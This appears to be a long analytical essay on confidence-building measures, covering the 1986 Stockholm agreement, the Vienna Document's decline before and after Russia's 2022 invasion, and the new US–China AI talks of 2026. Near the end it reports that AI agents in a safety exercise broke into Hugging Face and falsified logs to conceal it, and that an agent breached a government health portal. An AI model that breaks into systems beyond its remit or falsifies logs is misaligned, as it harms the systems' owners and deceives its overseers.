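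In April 1984 West European ministers suggested that the West discuss the non-use of force if the East would discuss concrete measures. Reagan made the offer privately to the Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, that month and publicly in Dublin in June. Moscow took until December to agree to two working groups, in effect accepting the offer as a basis for talks. In the session that began in January 1985, the East gave figures for the first time, proposing 30 days' notice of exercises by 20,000 or more ground troops. That January Shultz and Gromyko also agreed to resume nuclear negotiations.

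So the Soviet leadership before Gorbachev had accepted the conference and the larger zone, and was slowly moving towards better notification. Requiring 30 days' notice of manoeuvres involving 20,000 troops would have been a modest improvement on Helsinki. The two sides might well have reached an agreement like that without Gorbachev, though nobody can be sure.

They had made no progress on inspection. Lundin quotes Grinevsky's memoirs to show how the Soviet military saw it. Grinevsky tried to persuade Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff until September 1984, that openness would expose NATO's aggressive plans. Ogarkov unfolded a map of a recent exercise. Five black arrows ran into West Germany, and shading along the border marked where Soviet forces would make tens or even hundreds of nuclear strikes. He explained that the Soviet Union would not wait for an attack as it had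 in 1941, so its troops practised offensives, and it could not let the enemy learn its plans through notifications or inspectors.

Grinevsky wrote long afterwards and may have embellished the story. If it is roughly right, the General Staff had much to lose from inspections for a reason the earlier examples left out. Inspectors would have seen an army training to attack, and few Western governments would have believed that it was doing so out of fear. Inspections meant to reassure the West might well have alarmed it. The Soviet generals had good reason to refuse them unless they came to think a war unlikely, they changed their plans, or a superior overruled them.

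### Why Moscow accepted inspection

Gorbachev did not immediately change Soviet policy on inspection. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, finds that he wanted better relations from the start but had no concrete plan, and that policy stayed much the same while Gromyko remained foreign minister. Eduard Shevardnadze, who replaced Gromyko in July 1985, had no diplomatic experience, listened to his staff and left more to the negotiators. That September James Goodby, the American ambassador to the Stockholm conference, visited Moscow and agreed with his hosts on an outline of the final document. In October the thirty-five states informally dropped the subjects on which they had no hope of agreeing, such as the no-first-use pledge.

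The talks then stalled again. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, and Washington suspected propaganda. In April American aircraft bombed Libya, and Moscow cancelled a meeting of foreign ministers. By late May the British ambassador to the conference reported that most diplomats put the chance of an agreement at no better than even.

Britain and West Germany tried to rescue the conference with a compromise, which NATO endorsed in July. It would have raised the proposed threshold for notification to 10,000 troops and dropped the exchange of military information. Kosaka notes that it did not envisage on-site inspection, which the East strongly opposed. It would have strengthened the rules for observers instead. The United States regarded inspection as essential, so the allies might have quarrelled over it later. Still, after two and a half years of talks,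 Britain and West Germany had been ready to settle for much less than they eventually got.

A decision in Moscow broke the deadlock. On 26 June 1986 Gorbachev made the unusual move of inviting Grinevsky to a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, Ogarkov's successor, argued against inspection, but Gorbachev sided with Grinevsky. On 19 August Grinevsky told the conference that Moscow could agree to inspections, and ten days later Akhromeyev came to Stockholm to confirm it in person. Delegates quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK On-Site Checks in Breakthrough at Talks* said the conference had been essentially stalled since it opened.

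The story of the Politburo meeting comes largely from Grinevsky, who is its hero and may have exaggerated his role. But Hotta also concludes that Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and Grinevsky together overrode the KGB and the military. Hotta rejects the idea that the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 was decisive. If it had been, the disaster could have counted as a sudden lesson in shared danger.

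Gorbachev seems, in part, to have come to think better of the West. According to Kosaka, his "New Thinking" held that the Soviet Union should protect itself by political means and stop organising everything around a hypothetical and highly improbable war with the West. If he believed that, he had lowered his estimate of the threat, and secrecy about plans for such a war mattered less to him than to Ogarkov. But he also wanted calm abroad so that he could reform the economy at home, and he might have accepted inspectors for that reason without thinking any better of Washington. His views of the danger and of his country's needs changed together, and historians probably can't separate them.

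Only the Soviet leadership had to change its mind before an agreement was possible. The West was less secretive to begin with and had less to lose from inspectors, so it could sign without changing its opinion much. Robert Barry, the American negotiator at the end of the talks, testified nine days after they closed at a hearing published as the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986). The commission is an American body made up mostly of members of Congress. Barry welcomed the agreement but called its implementation "a big if". Senator Alfonse D'Amato, who chaired the hearing, doubted Soviet sincerity and asked how a government that violated its own citizens' rights could be expected to respect an agreement.

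### What Stockholm added

Even after accepting inspection in principle, Moscow pushed to limit how many inspections it would face. The West wanted a quota on the inspections each state could request, which would have suited NATO's sixteen members, while the East wanted a quota on the inspections each state had to receive. The states settled on the Eastern formula, with a limit of three. To illustrate the difference with invented values, suppose the agreement was worth 4 units to Moscow if the West was peaceful, and Moscow would lose 1 unit in secrets per inspection if the West was hostile. If each NATO member could make one request a year and all sixteen chose the Soviet Union, L would be 16, and Moscow would need to be 80 per cent sure that the West was peaceful. With a limit of three, L would be 3, and Moscow would need to be only about 43 per cent sure.

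The last serious dispute over inspection was about who would provide the aircraft. The East wanted the host to provide them, so that inspectors could not spy from their own, and NATO feared that the host would supply defective ones. Eleven days before the deadline, Moscow called its two chief negotiators home. In the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Recalls Top Negotiators From Stockholm Security Talks*, a Soviet delegate complained that his side had "made one concession after another and obtained nothing in return". Under a West German compromise, the inspecting and host states would choose the aircraft by mutual agreement, although Barry described the outcome as inspection from the host's own aircraft. The delegates stopped the conference clock on 19 September to stay within their deadline and finished on 22 September.

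Under the Stockholm Document, a state that suspected a violation could send four inspectors for 48 hours, by land, by air or both. States had to give one to two years' notice of very large exercises. The measures took effect in January 1987, and American officers carried out the first inspection that August, of a Soviet exercise near Minsk. The table compares the main terms with those of Helsinki and of the first Vienna Document, which the CSCE states adopted on 17 November 1990.

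| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of exercises | 21 days, above 25,000 troops | 42 days, from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | As Stockholm |
| Area in the Soviet Union | 250 km from the European border | Everything west of the Urals | As Stockholm |
| Observers | If the host wishes | Compulsory invitation from 17,000 troops (5,000 if airborne or amphibious) | As Stockholm |
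| Inspection | None | Up to three a year in each state, with no right of refusal | As Stockholm, plus visits to check declared units |
| Yearly data | None | Calendar of exercises | Calendar, plus lists of units with their strength, location and main weapons |
| Unusual activity | No rule | No rule | Explanation within 48 hours of a request |

Three inspections a year could not have done much to prevent a surprise attack. Lundin thinks they were valuable because they created confidence that the participating states intended to comply. That makes accepting inspection a costly signal in Kydd's sense, since a Soviet leader with Ogarkov's plans and priorities would have refused it. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1986) argued instead that Moscow had given up very little in the agreement, which did not change the military balance and would not stop the Soviet Union from sending tanks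 into another city as it had into Prague. Both views may be right, since inspection did little to reduce Soviet military strength but broke a habit of secrecy that the army and the KGB cared about a great deal.

The biggest change between Stockholm and Vienna was the yearly list of units. The West had wanted something like it in 1986 but failed to get it. Barry complained that Moscow would not even name the divisions taking part in its exercises, which NATO countries had been doing since 1975. When the Vienna measures were agreed in November 1990, the Berlin Wall had been open for a year, Germany had united six weeks earlier and the Warsaw Pact was falling apart. This is a clear example of perceptions shifting first, and it supports the generals' view. But agreeing to the list was also a smaller concession by then, because two days later the members of the two alliances signed a treaty limiting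 their tanks, artillery and aircraft, under which they would exchange much the same information anyway.

### Did the talks change relations?

Kosaka's 2026 paper makes the fullest case that continuing to discuss and develop CBMs helped transform international relations in Europe. He writes that the talks gave East and West a channel of communication in early 1984 and became the first step in superpower arms control in 1985. In his view, the 1986 agreement then opened the way to inspections in later treaties, beginning with the 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles.

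The claim about 1984 is the best supported. Shultz and Gromyko met because of the conference and agreed there to restart other talks. Kosaka also cites the deputy director of a Soviet research institute, who said that Moscow would not have agreed to resume if the talks had been bilateral. This is good evidence that a multilateral forum helped two governments that found it humiliating to approach each other directly. But the conference had not yet agreed on any measures, so the credit belongs to the meeting rather than to CBMs. A conference on another subject might have helped as much if both foreign ministers had had a reason to attend.

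Kosaka's claim about 1985 is more modest than it sounds. When Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva that November, their joint statement noted progress in only one arms negotiation, the Stockholm talks. But Kosaka himself observes that the other negotiations did not follow.

Stockholm may well have made the missile treaty easier, since Soviet negotiators who had accepted inspectors at exercises could hardly go on insisting that all inspection was espionage. In his memoirs, Shevardnadze described the decision to accept them as crossing "a historical threshold". But the two agreements may have had a common cause. He and Gorbachev made both decisions within about eighteen months of each other, and a leadership willing to scrap its missiles might have accepted inspectors for that purpose even without the Stockholm agreement.

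As the first section noted, Fisher finds that nobody has clearly shown that CBMs caused the change in relations. Lundin worked on the talks, so he has more reason than most to credit CBMs, but he advises "extreme caution" about what caused the end of the Cold War. He points out that much of the disarmament that followed was unilateral, and that an inspection agreement can result from change as easily as it can start it.

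Lundin also gives the best small piece of evidence for the officials' view. From 1987 Soviet and East German officers came to watch exercises in West Germany, and some of them had never visited a Western country or met a Western soldier. Lundin was present when an East German colonel asked a tank crewman where he came from. The man replied "drüben", or "over there", which to an East German meant that he had left East Germany, and nobody spoke. These visits can't explain Gorbachev's decision, because he made it before any of them took place. Many such meetings may still have changed how officers thought, as Adler would expect.

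The order therefore differed between negotiations, modest measures and intrusive measures. Governments did not need to see each other's intentions as less hostile before negotiating. They agreed to talk in 1983 and did so through 1984 out of fear, habit and concern for public opinion. Modest measures required little improvement in those perceptions. Détente preceded the Helsinki notifications, but relations were bad when Brezhnev offered a wider zone and when Chernenko's government was moving gradually towards earlier notice. Intrusive measures came only after a change of leadership in Moscow, and governments exchanged the most revealing data only when the Cold War was nearly over.

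This supports what the generals said about inspection, but it does not show that they were right to advise waiting. When Gorbachev changed his mind in 1986, he had a conference in session, an outline text, experienced negotiators and a deadline three months away. If the West had refused to talk until Moscow's behaviour improved, he would have had none of these. As in Argentina and Brazil, the earlier work probably saved time. But an open negotiation did not guarantee a result. The talks on troops in Central Europe, which began in 1973, were also under way when Gorbachev changed his mind, and they ended in 1989 without an agreement.

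Stockholm's contribution can't be measured directly, because there is no record of the years after 1985 with Gorbachev in power and no conference. The closest evidence is his speech to the United Nations in December 1988, when he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million men without waiting for a treaty. Darilek reports that the speech helped to calm Western fears. Gorbachev could presumably have given it even if Europe had never had any CBMs, which suggests that relations would have improved without them. But foreign inspectors had by then been visiting Soviet exercises for more than a year, and nobody can say whether, without those visits, he would have cut so deeply or the West would have believed him so readily.

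## What happened to the Vienna Document when relations soured

European governments agreed to share their most revealing military data only as the Cold War ended. If better relations made that possible, worse relations might undo it. The generals, who want perceptions to shift first, would expect a state that comes to think worse of its rival to drop the measures that expose it most and keep the rest, as Seoul did in November 2023. The officials, who think measures can create trust, would hope that two decades of visits and data exchanges had created enough trust to outlast a quarrel. The Vienna Document is a good test of both views because some of its measures reveal much more than others, and it stayed in force while relations between Russia and the West went from fairly good to openly hostile.

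### How the 2011 version works

The CSCE became the OSCE in 1995 and now has 57 participating states. Its Forum for Security Co-operation, which meets in Vienna and handles military matters, reissued the agreement on 30 November 2011 as the *Vienna Document 2011 on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*. The commitments are politically but not legally binding, and in Russia they apply only west of the Urals.

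By 15 December each year, every state sends the others a list of its land and air units, with their strength, location and main weapons. It also shares its defence plans and budget. To check the list, another state may make an evaluation visit to a declared unit. Each state must accept one visit a year for every sixty declared units, up to fifteen visits. Inspections cover an area instead of a unit, and a state has to accept only three a year. States hurry to request them, so a country's quota may be used up within a few months.

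A state must give 42 days' notice of an exercise that involves at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks or 250 pieces of heavy artillery. It must also invite observers if the exercise involves at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. Both thresholds are lower than those agreed at Stockholm, but the rules have two large gaps. The count covers only forces under a single operational command, so a government can hold several exercises at once and declare each separately. And if the troops themselves had no warning, the state need not announce the exercise until it starts, and need not invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours.

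For activity that nobody has announced, there is a procedure for asking questions:

1. A state worried by unusual, unscheduled and militarily significant activity away from normal peacetime bases asks the state responsible to explain it.
2. That state must reply within 48 hours, and all the others receive copies of the question and the answer.
3. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the first state may call a meeting with the second, again within 48 hours. Other interested states may attend.
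4. Either of them may then call a meeting of all 57 states, which can recommend measures but cannot impose any.

An innocent state loses very little by answering, but a state preparing an attack loses a good deal, because it must either reveal something or tell a lie that events may soon expose. In Kydd's terms, a full answer is a costly signal.

### Stalled updates and uncounted troops

The 2011 reissue ended an eleven-year deadlock, according to the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*, an article on its adoption. The reissue made no major military changes and kept the notification thresholds set in 1992. The states had agreed to reissue the text at least every five years. They made smaller additions in 2012 and 2013, but the 2016 deadline passed without a new edition, and there has been none since.

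By then Russia had annexed Crimea. Western governments wanted lower thresholds, more inspections and tighter rules on surprise exercises. Germany, which chaired the OSCE in 2016, also proposed strengthening the procedure for querying unusual activity. According to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*, Russian negotiators preferred to carry out the existing text with its later additions. Moscow also said it saw no sense in modernising the document while NATO was trying to contain Russia. This is the generals' argument, but it also suited a government that was using the document's gaps. In December 2020, 43 of the states called for an update, but adopting one required consensus in the OSCE.

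Russia revived large surprise exercises in 2013. On 26 February 2014 Vladimir Putin ordered one with about 150,000 troops in western Russia, and the next day armed men without insignia seized the Crimean parliament. Darilek had pointed out the same weakness in the Stockholm rules.

Western governments also accused Russia of dividing large exercises into parts too small to report. For Zapad-2017, a joint exercise, Belarus and Russia announced 12,700 troops, just under the 13,000 at which the full rules would have required them to invite observers. Western estimates that included linked exercises elsewhere ranged from several tens of thousands to 100,000. The announced figure reassured hardly anyone, because every defence ministry in Europe knew the threshold. By contrast, NATO gave notice of its own exercise in Norway the following year, which involved about 50,000 troops, and Russian observers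 attended.

### Ukraine in 2014

During the first year of the conflict in Ukraine, states used the Vienna Document more than its reputation might suggest. Ukraine invited foreign officers in March 2014, but armed men turned them back at the edge of Crimea. In April, separatists in Sloviansk seized a German-led inspection team and held most of its members for eight days. By October, 27 states had carried out 19 inspections and other verification visits in Ukraine, and 11 states, including Ukraine, had carried out five in Russia. The teams in Ukraine could not work in the areas that Kyiv did not control.

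Ukraine opened itself to inspections because it wanted witnesses. Moscow had accused Kyiv of preparing to use force against Ukraine's Russian speakers, so Kyiv benefited when foreign officers found no such preparations. For a state in that position, inspections have a large G and almost no L.

The visits in Russia led to an argument about what they had shown. Russian officials said foreign inspectors had found no unusual activity near the border, and that Russia's forces there were doing nothing it had to report. A Western statement that April, Scoop's *Military Activities of Russia on the Border with Ukraine*, disputed this, saying that enough troops and weapons were present to pass the reporting thresholds. It added that a state may query unusual activity whatever its size. The Russian scholar Andrei Zagorski writes in *The Future of European Arms Control and the OSCE* that inspections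 in general may leave the picture unclear and give the parties something new to quarrel over. He warns that when mistrust is deep, CSBMs can even reinforce the bad opinions each side already holds.

### The questions of 2021 and 2022

In the spring of 2021, Russia gathered more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine. Ukraine asked for an explanation under the Vienna Document. Russia denied that anything unusual was happening and stayed away from the meetings that followed. It then withdrew some of the troops and did not invade that year.

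The build-up resumed in the autumn. In early January 2022 Russia suspended the visits that other states used to check its yearly data, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. On 26 January its delegation voluntarily briefed the forum on an exercise with Belarus and assured the other states that troop and weapon numbers were below the threshold for notification. A week later it dismissed talk of an imminent invasion as "hysteria" and said that Russia had no such plans. At the time, NATO estimated that Russia would have 30,000 troops in Belarus. The UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office recalled both Russian statements in *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations* (2026).

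Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked Belarus about the exercise. Belarus replied, but Britain says neither Belarus nor Russia engaged seriously with the procedure. On 11 February Ukraine asked Russia to explain the forces near its border. More than 140,000 Russian soldiers were by then within striking distance, the Kyiv Post reported in *Ukraine triggers risk reduction measure through OSCE*. Two days later Dmytro Kuleba, the foreign minister, said Russia had not replied by the deadline and asked for a meeting within 48 hours, according to the Kyiv Post's *Ukraine calls for urgent OSCE meeting after Russia ignores Kyiv request*. Russia attended none of the required meetings. Tanner (2025) writes in *European Security in Flux* that Russia also turned down requests for inspections in the last days before the invasion. The exercise in Belarus was due to end on 20 February, but that day the Belarusian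 defence minister said it would continue. Russian forces invaded on 24 February, some of them from Belarus.

The generals' threshold explains only part of this. Russia suspended the verification visits first, which fits the idea that it was dropping the measures that exposed it most. But attending a meeting in Vienna normally exposes a state to very little. Attendance became risky for Russia because of what it was planning, so the order of events depended more on Russia's own intentions than on its opinion of the West.

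### After the invasion

The generals had worried that a hostile neighbour would use a list of units to pick targets. In November 2022 Ukraine said it would not take part in the next data exchange. It was under daily missile attack, so it is understandable that it would not send Russia a list of its garrisons. The Czech Republic had already suspended its commitments towards Russia in July. Moscow cited both decisions when it announced that it would send no data either. *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2023) dates the announcement to 16 January 2023. A Russian diplomat told TASS, the state news agency, that Ukraine's army might use the information. Russia nonetheless said it was not renouncing the Vienna Document.

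Russia still hasn't formally left the Vienna Document. In May 2025 Estonia, then chairing the forum, wrote to ask why Russia had sent no data on its defence planning for 2024, or for two other exchanges of military information. The Russian delegation to the OSCE (2025) answered on 11 June by complaining of Western double standards. Belarus was more forthcoming that September, when it invited foreign officers to watch the Zapad-2025 exercise and Americans came. Belarus was then trying to improve relations with Washington, so the visit is probably better evidence of that effort than of the state of European confidence-building.

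The wider arms control system fared worse than the Vienna Document. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe had limited tanks, artillery and aircraft since 1990. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and left on 7 November 2023, and NATO's members then moved to suspend the treaty too (Meduza, *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 2023). The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, and Russia followed in December 2021.

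The Vienna Document may have outlasted them partly because it is easy to ignore. A government can stop sending data without withdrawing from a treaty or giving months of notice. Zagorski, writing during the war, calls the document "not operational". He also thinks its formal survival would be a good argument for resuming it later, since every state has already agreed to it.

Some measures against accidents did better. Zagorski reports that the Russian General Staff and NATO headquarters set up an emergency hotline in 2022, the year their other channels closed. People who think shared danger is enough for such measures to work would predict this. Neither side trusted the other, but both wanted to avoid a war between Russia and NATO, and the hotline revealed little about either side's forces.

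### Why the regime built so little confidence

Russian and Western officers had visited each other's bases since the end of the Cold War, but there is no sign that this restrained Moscow in 2014 or 2022, as the officials had hoped it would. Adler could reply that the officers who attended the seminars did not make the decision to invade. Putin is generally thought to have consulted very few people before the invasion. Even so, habits formed among mid-ranking officers give little protection in a country where one man decides.

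Thomas Hughes looked for an explanation in the design of the measures. Writing in the *Journal of Trust Research* in 2024, he asked why the Cold War regime had done so little to persuade its members of each other's good intentions. He gives three reasons in *Is security still the chiefest enemy?*

First, governments bargained over the terms, so the resulting transparency was incomplete. Each wanted to see a great deal of what the others were doing while revealing little itself. In 1989, for example, there were complaints that Soviet units were exercising under special designations, which made it hard for observers to tell which troops they were watching.

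Hughes also argues that negotiators confused confidence with security, and so concentrated on an adversary's military capabilities instead of its intentions. He reproduces a list of seven NATO aims from October 1983 that supports this. They include greater openness in the East, less Soviet secrecy and a lower risk of surprise attack. None is to convince Moscow that NATO was harmless, although Soviet leaders were badly frightened that autumn.

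His remaining reason is that the rules did not adjust as technology changed what counted as a threat nearby.

Hughes studied the Cold War, but all three faults also appear in the later Vienna Document. States set its thresholds by bargaining, and Zapad-2017 fell just below one of them. In January 2022 other governments wanted to know whether Russia would invade, and the Russian delegation answered with a statement about numbers. States still count tanks and artillery pieces under the document, but Russia opened the war with cruise and ballistic missiles, and both armies now depend on drones.

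It is less clear that a better design would have changed the outcome. Lower thresholds would have closed some gaps and made it harder for Russia to claim that it was within the rules. But a state that ignores a 48-hour deadline can ignore a stricter one. Negotiators may also have concentrated on capability because, unlike intent, it was something they could check. The three faults don't explain the war, though they help explain why the measures built little confidence in quiet years.

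### Failure or warning

Critics of the measures can cite the fact that states used the procedure for clarifying an unexplained build-up in time, and the invasion took place anyway. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Russia must cease threats and attacks against civilians and civilian infrastructure* (2026), Britain told the forum that CSBMs cannot stop a state determined to escalate and "were not designed to". It called Russia's and Belarus's refusal to engage "an important early warning signal". Zagorski, writing from Moscow, reaches a similar view. He compares the measures to the canary that miners took underground to detect gas, and writes that the irregularities before the invasion apparently served that purpose.

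One of the aims NATO listed in 1983 was to make it hard for the Warsaw Pact to attack effectively while still honouring the measures. An attacker would have to either give up some surprise or visibly break the rules. Russia later broke them in plain view of the other states.

The British reply is not entirely convincing, because the official aims of the 1980s, as summarised by Ben-Horin and colleagues, included making intimidation and surprise attack less likely, and both are deliberate acts. The measures failed against intimidation, since Russia massed its army on a neighbour's border twice in a year and made demands of NATO while it did so. They were hardly tested against misunderstanding, because the build-up was deliberate. They helped somewhat against surprise, but late. Washington had been warning of an invasion since the previous autumn, based on its own intelligence, and anyone could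 buy satellite photographs of the camps.

How much did the refusal add? That depends on how often a state refuses when it is not about to attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in mid-February 2022 an analyst thought an invasion as likely as not. A state about to attack would refuse to answer nine times in ten. If a state that was only bluffing would refuse one time in ten, the refusal should raise the analyst's estimate to

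0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90

But Russia had also stayed away in April 2021, when no invasion followed. If the analyst concluded that a bluffing Russia would refuse six times in ten, the estimate would rise only to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60

A refusal to answer is therefore a stronger warning from a state that normally answers than from one that often doesn't. Each time Russia split an exercise or missed a meeting from 2014 onwards, its next lapse became less informative. This is a reason to take minor violations seriously when they happen, even if the particular exercise is harmless.

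The opposite danger is false confidence, where a government believes a reassurance it should have doubted. Russia offered one on 26 January, and several governments misjudged the situation, but there is little sign that the briefing misled them. France's chief of the defence staff said afterwards that his services had thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much. They had reasoned from Russia's interests rather than from anything said in Vienna, which fits Yarhi-Milo's account of how people judge intent. By 2022 the measures had lost so much credibility that they could hardly have given anyone false confidence.

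The Vienna Document therefore has a weak record of creating trust. States complied best in the 1990s and 2000s, when they already had reasons to think well of each other, and stopped when they no longer did. The document worked better as an indicator of relations, since Russia's compliance fell as its relations with the West got worse, and fell furthest in the weeks before it attacked. But governments know that others draw conclusions from their compliance and can adjust it accordingly, as Belarus seems to have done in 2025. A government planning a war could likewise deceive its neighbours by complying in full until the last day.

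### Repair now or wait

The Secretary General of the OSCE, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, wants to start modernising the Vienna Document and related agreements while the war continues. He presented a five-point plan at a conference in Vienna in June 2026, according to Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control* (2026). States would aim for forces sufficient for defence instead of equal numbers. They would try to curb military coercion as well as troop levels, and would share a current picture of the situation instead of old data. Ignazio Cassis, the Swiss foreign minister and the OSCE's chair for 2026, told the same conference that governments had created the organisation for times of division. Others, including Miotto (2025) in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, have suggested extending the document to new technology.

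An article that the OSCE secretariat published for the occasion states the officials' argument directly: verified transparency "does not require trust to begin". Its example is the former Yugoslavia. In June 1996 Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia and what was then the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia agreed to limit their heavy weapons and inspect each other's bases. By November 1997 they had eliminated more than 6,500 weapons, and by 2026 the total had passed 10,000, after more than 830 inspections. Soldiers who had just been fighting each other did this without much trust, but only after a peace agreement, with a NATO-led force in Bosnia to uphold it. The example shows that a settlement can be enough for such measures to work, even without reconciliation. It therefore supports waiting for a settlement at least as much as starting now.

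La Nouvelle Tribune's *OSCE : la Russie et la Biélorussie dénoncent la militarisation de l'Europe* (2026) reports that Russia and Belarus told the OSCE's ministerial meeting in Lugano on 4 December 2026 that conditions did not exist for discussing an update of conventional arms control. They first want NATO and the European Union to deal with the "root causes" of the crisis, by which Moscow largely means Western policy, including support for Ukraine. While the generals asked for evidence that a rival meant no harm, Russia is asking its rivals to change their policies, and thinking better of them would not by itself meet that demand.

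Many Western governments are also in no hurry. Zagorski notes that several NATO members doubted the value of arms control with Russia even before 2022, and that the war seems to have made them more sceptical. He expects neither side to consider limits on forces until it has finished its current build-up. In his view, returning to the existing document would be the logical first step after the war, but substantially revising it would be harder than before 2022.

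The OSCE decides by consensus, so an early revision of the Vienna Document is unlikely whatever its merits. When the Lugano meeting opened, the 57 states had not agreed on who would chair the organization the following month, and neither the Russian foreign minister nor the American secretary of state attended, according to ABC Color's *La OSCE abre su consejo ministerial con dudas* (2026). The states had, however, approved a budget for the first time since 2021. Cassis conceded that the conditions for a just peace in Ukraine did not yet exist, and offered the OSCE's experience to help carry out a later agreement.

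Preparation does not need consensus, and the two camps are closer on it than they sound. Tanner, a former adviser to the OSCE, would keep the organization's expertise, its standards for monitoring a ceasefire and its ability to send people quickly. Zagorski has sketched an arrangement that might need them. Ukraine and Russia would limit forces on both sides of a ceasefire line and ban exercises there, and each would send its own inspectors to check, supported by unarmed international monitors. He admits that this is ambitious. Both governments would leave themselves very exposed to a rival they had good reason to fear, though each would also want to know whether the other was using the ceasefire to prepare a new offensive.

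Drafting such rules in advance would save time, as the outline text did at Stockholm in 1986. Negotiators could also start on the question of who can admit inspectors to Crimea and the occupied regions, which no improvement in trust will settle. Inspectors need the host's permission, and both Kyiv and Moscow claim to be the host there. A state that asked Moscow for access would seem to recognise the annexation, but if it asked Kyiv, its inspectors could not get in.

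## Whether US–China dialogue on AI should wait

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, although they were still quarrelling over chips, tariffs and Taiwan. The arrangement is too new to be judged by its results. But the events that led to it give some evidence on whether threat perceptions had to shift first, and the history of other channels between the two governments suggests how well this one might hold.

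### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on government talks about AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology, and the two sides announced no agreement and no date for a second round. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This required no concession from either government, since neither had said it wanted to give AI that control.

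Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. The two meetings produced new trade and investment bodies, a longer tariff truce and a promise of better communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. On 20 September, shortly before the second meeting, the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, held trade talks in New York and also discussed AI, according to Caixin's *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, in a statement carried by Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva talks had been separate, and diplomats and White House staff ran them.

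On 25 September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue and an incident channel. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's text, which says the leaders agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to exchange views on risks and benefits, next in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House fact sheet includes the same two commitments. In it, however, the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and claims that both sides agreed to use that name, while the Chinese text kept "AI". The difference is harmless, but it shows that each government wrote its own account, which could matter if they later disagree about what they promised.

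Describing the American aims in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

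It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. On 8 October the Chinese foreign ministry declined to give the date or say whether senior officials would attend, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month. By 4 December neither government seems to have announced that it had happened.

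Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put this into a written statement. The Chinese account, carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but it does not mention armed forces. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, which Washington has not explained. The understanding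 covers more than the Lima statement did, but the Lima statement appeared in both governments' accounts.

### Which perception had changed

In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents, programs that act online on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents ran on OpenAI models, were taking part in a safety exercise, and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that in September Bessent spoke of reaching agreement with China on major risks such as runaway agents.

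This sequence strongly supports the view that shared danger is enough for confidence-building. Two governments see how a machine might start a dispute that neither intended, and within months they agree on a way to notify each other. In an article quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche writes that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

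But in both break-ins, an American company's agents got into systems outside China, so Beijing had to infer that the same thing could happen to it, or that a Chinese company's agents could do it to someone else. The Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, frightened Washington and Moscow directly before they set up the 1963 hotline. Biden and Xi had also agreed to talk about AI nearly three years before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't explain why the two governments wanted talks, though it may explain why they added a channel for incidents.

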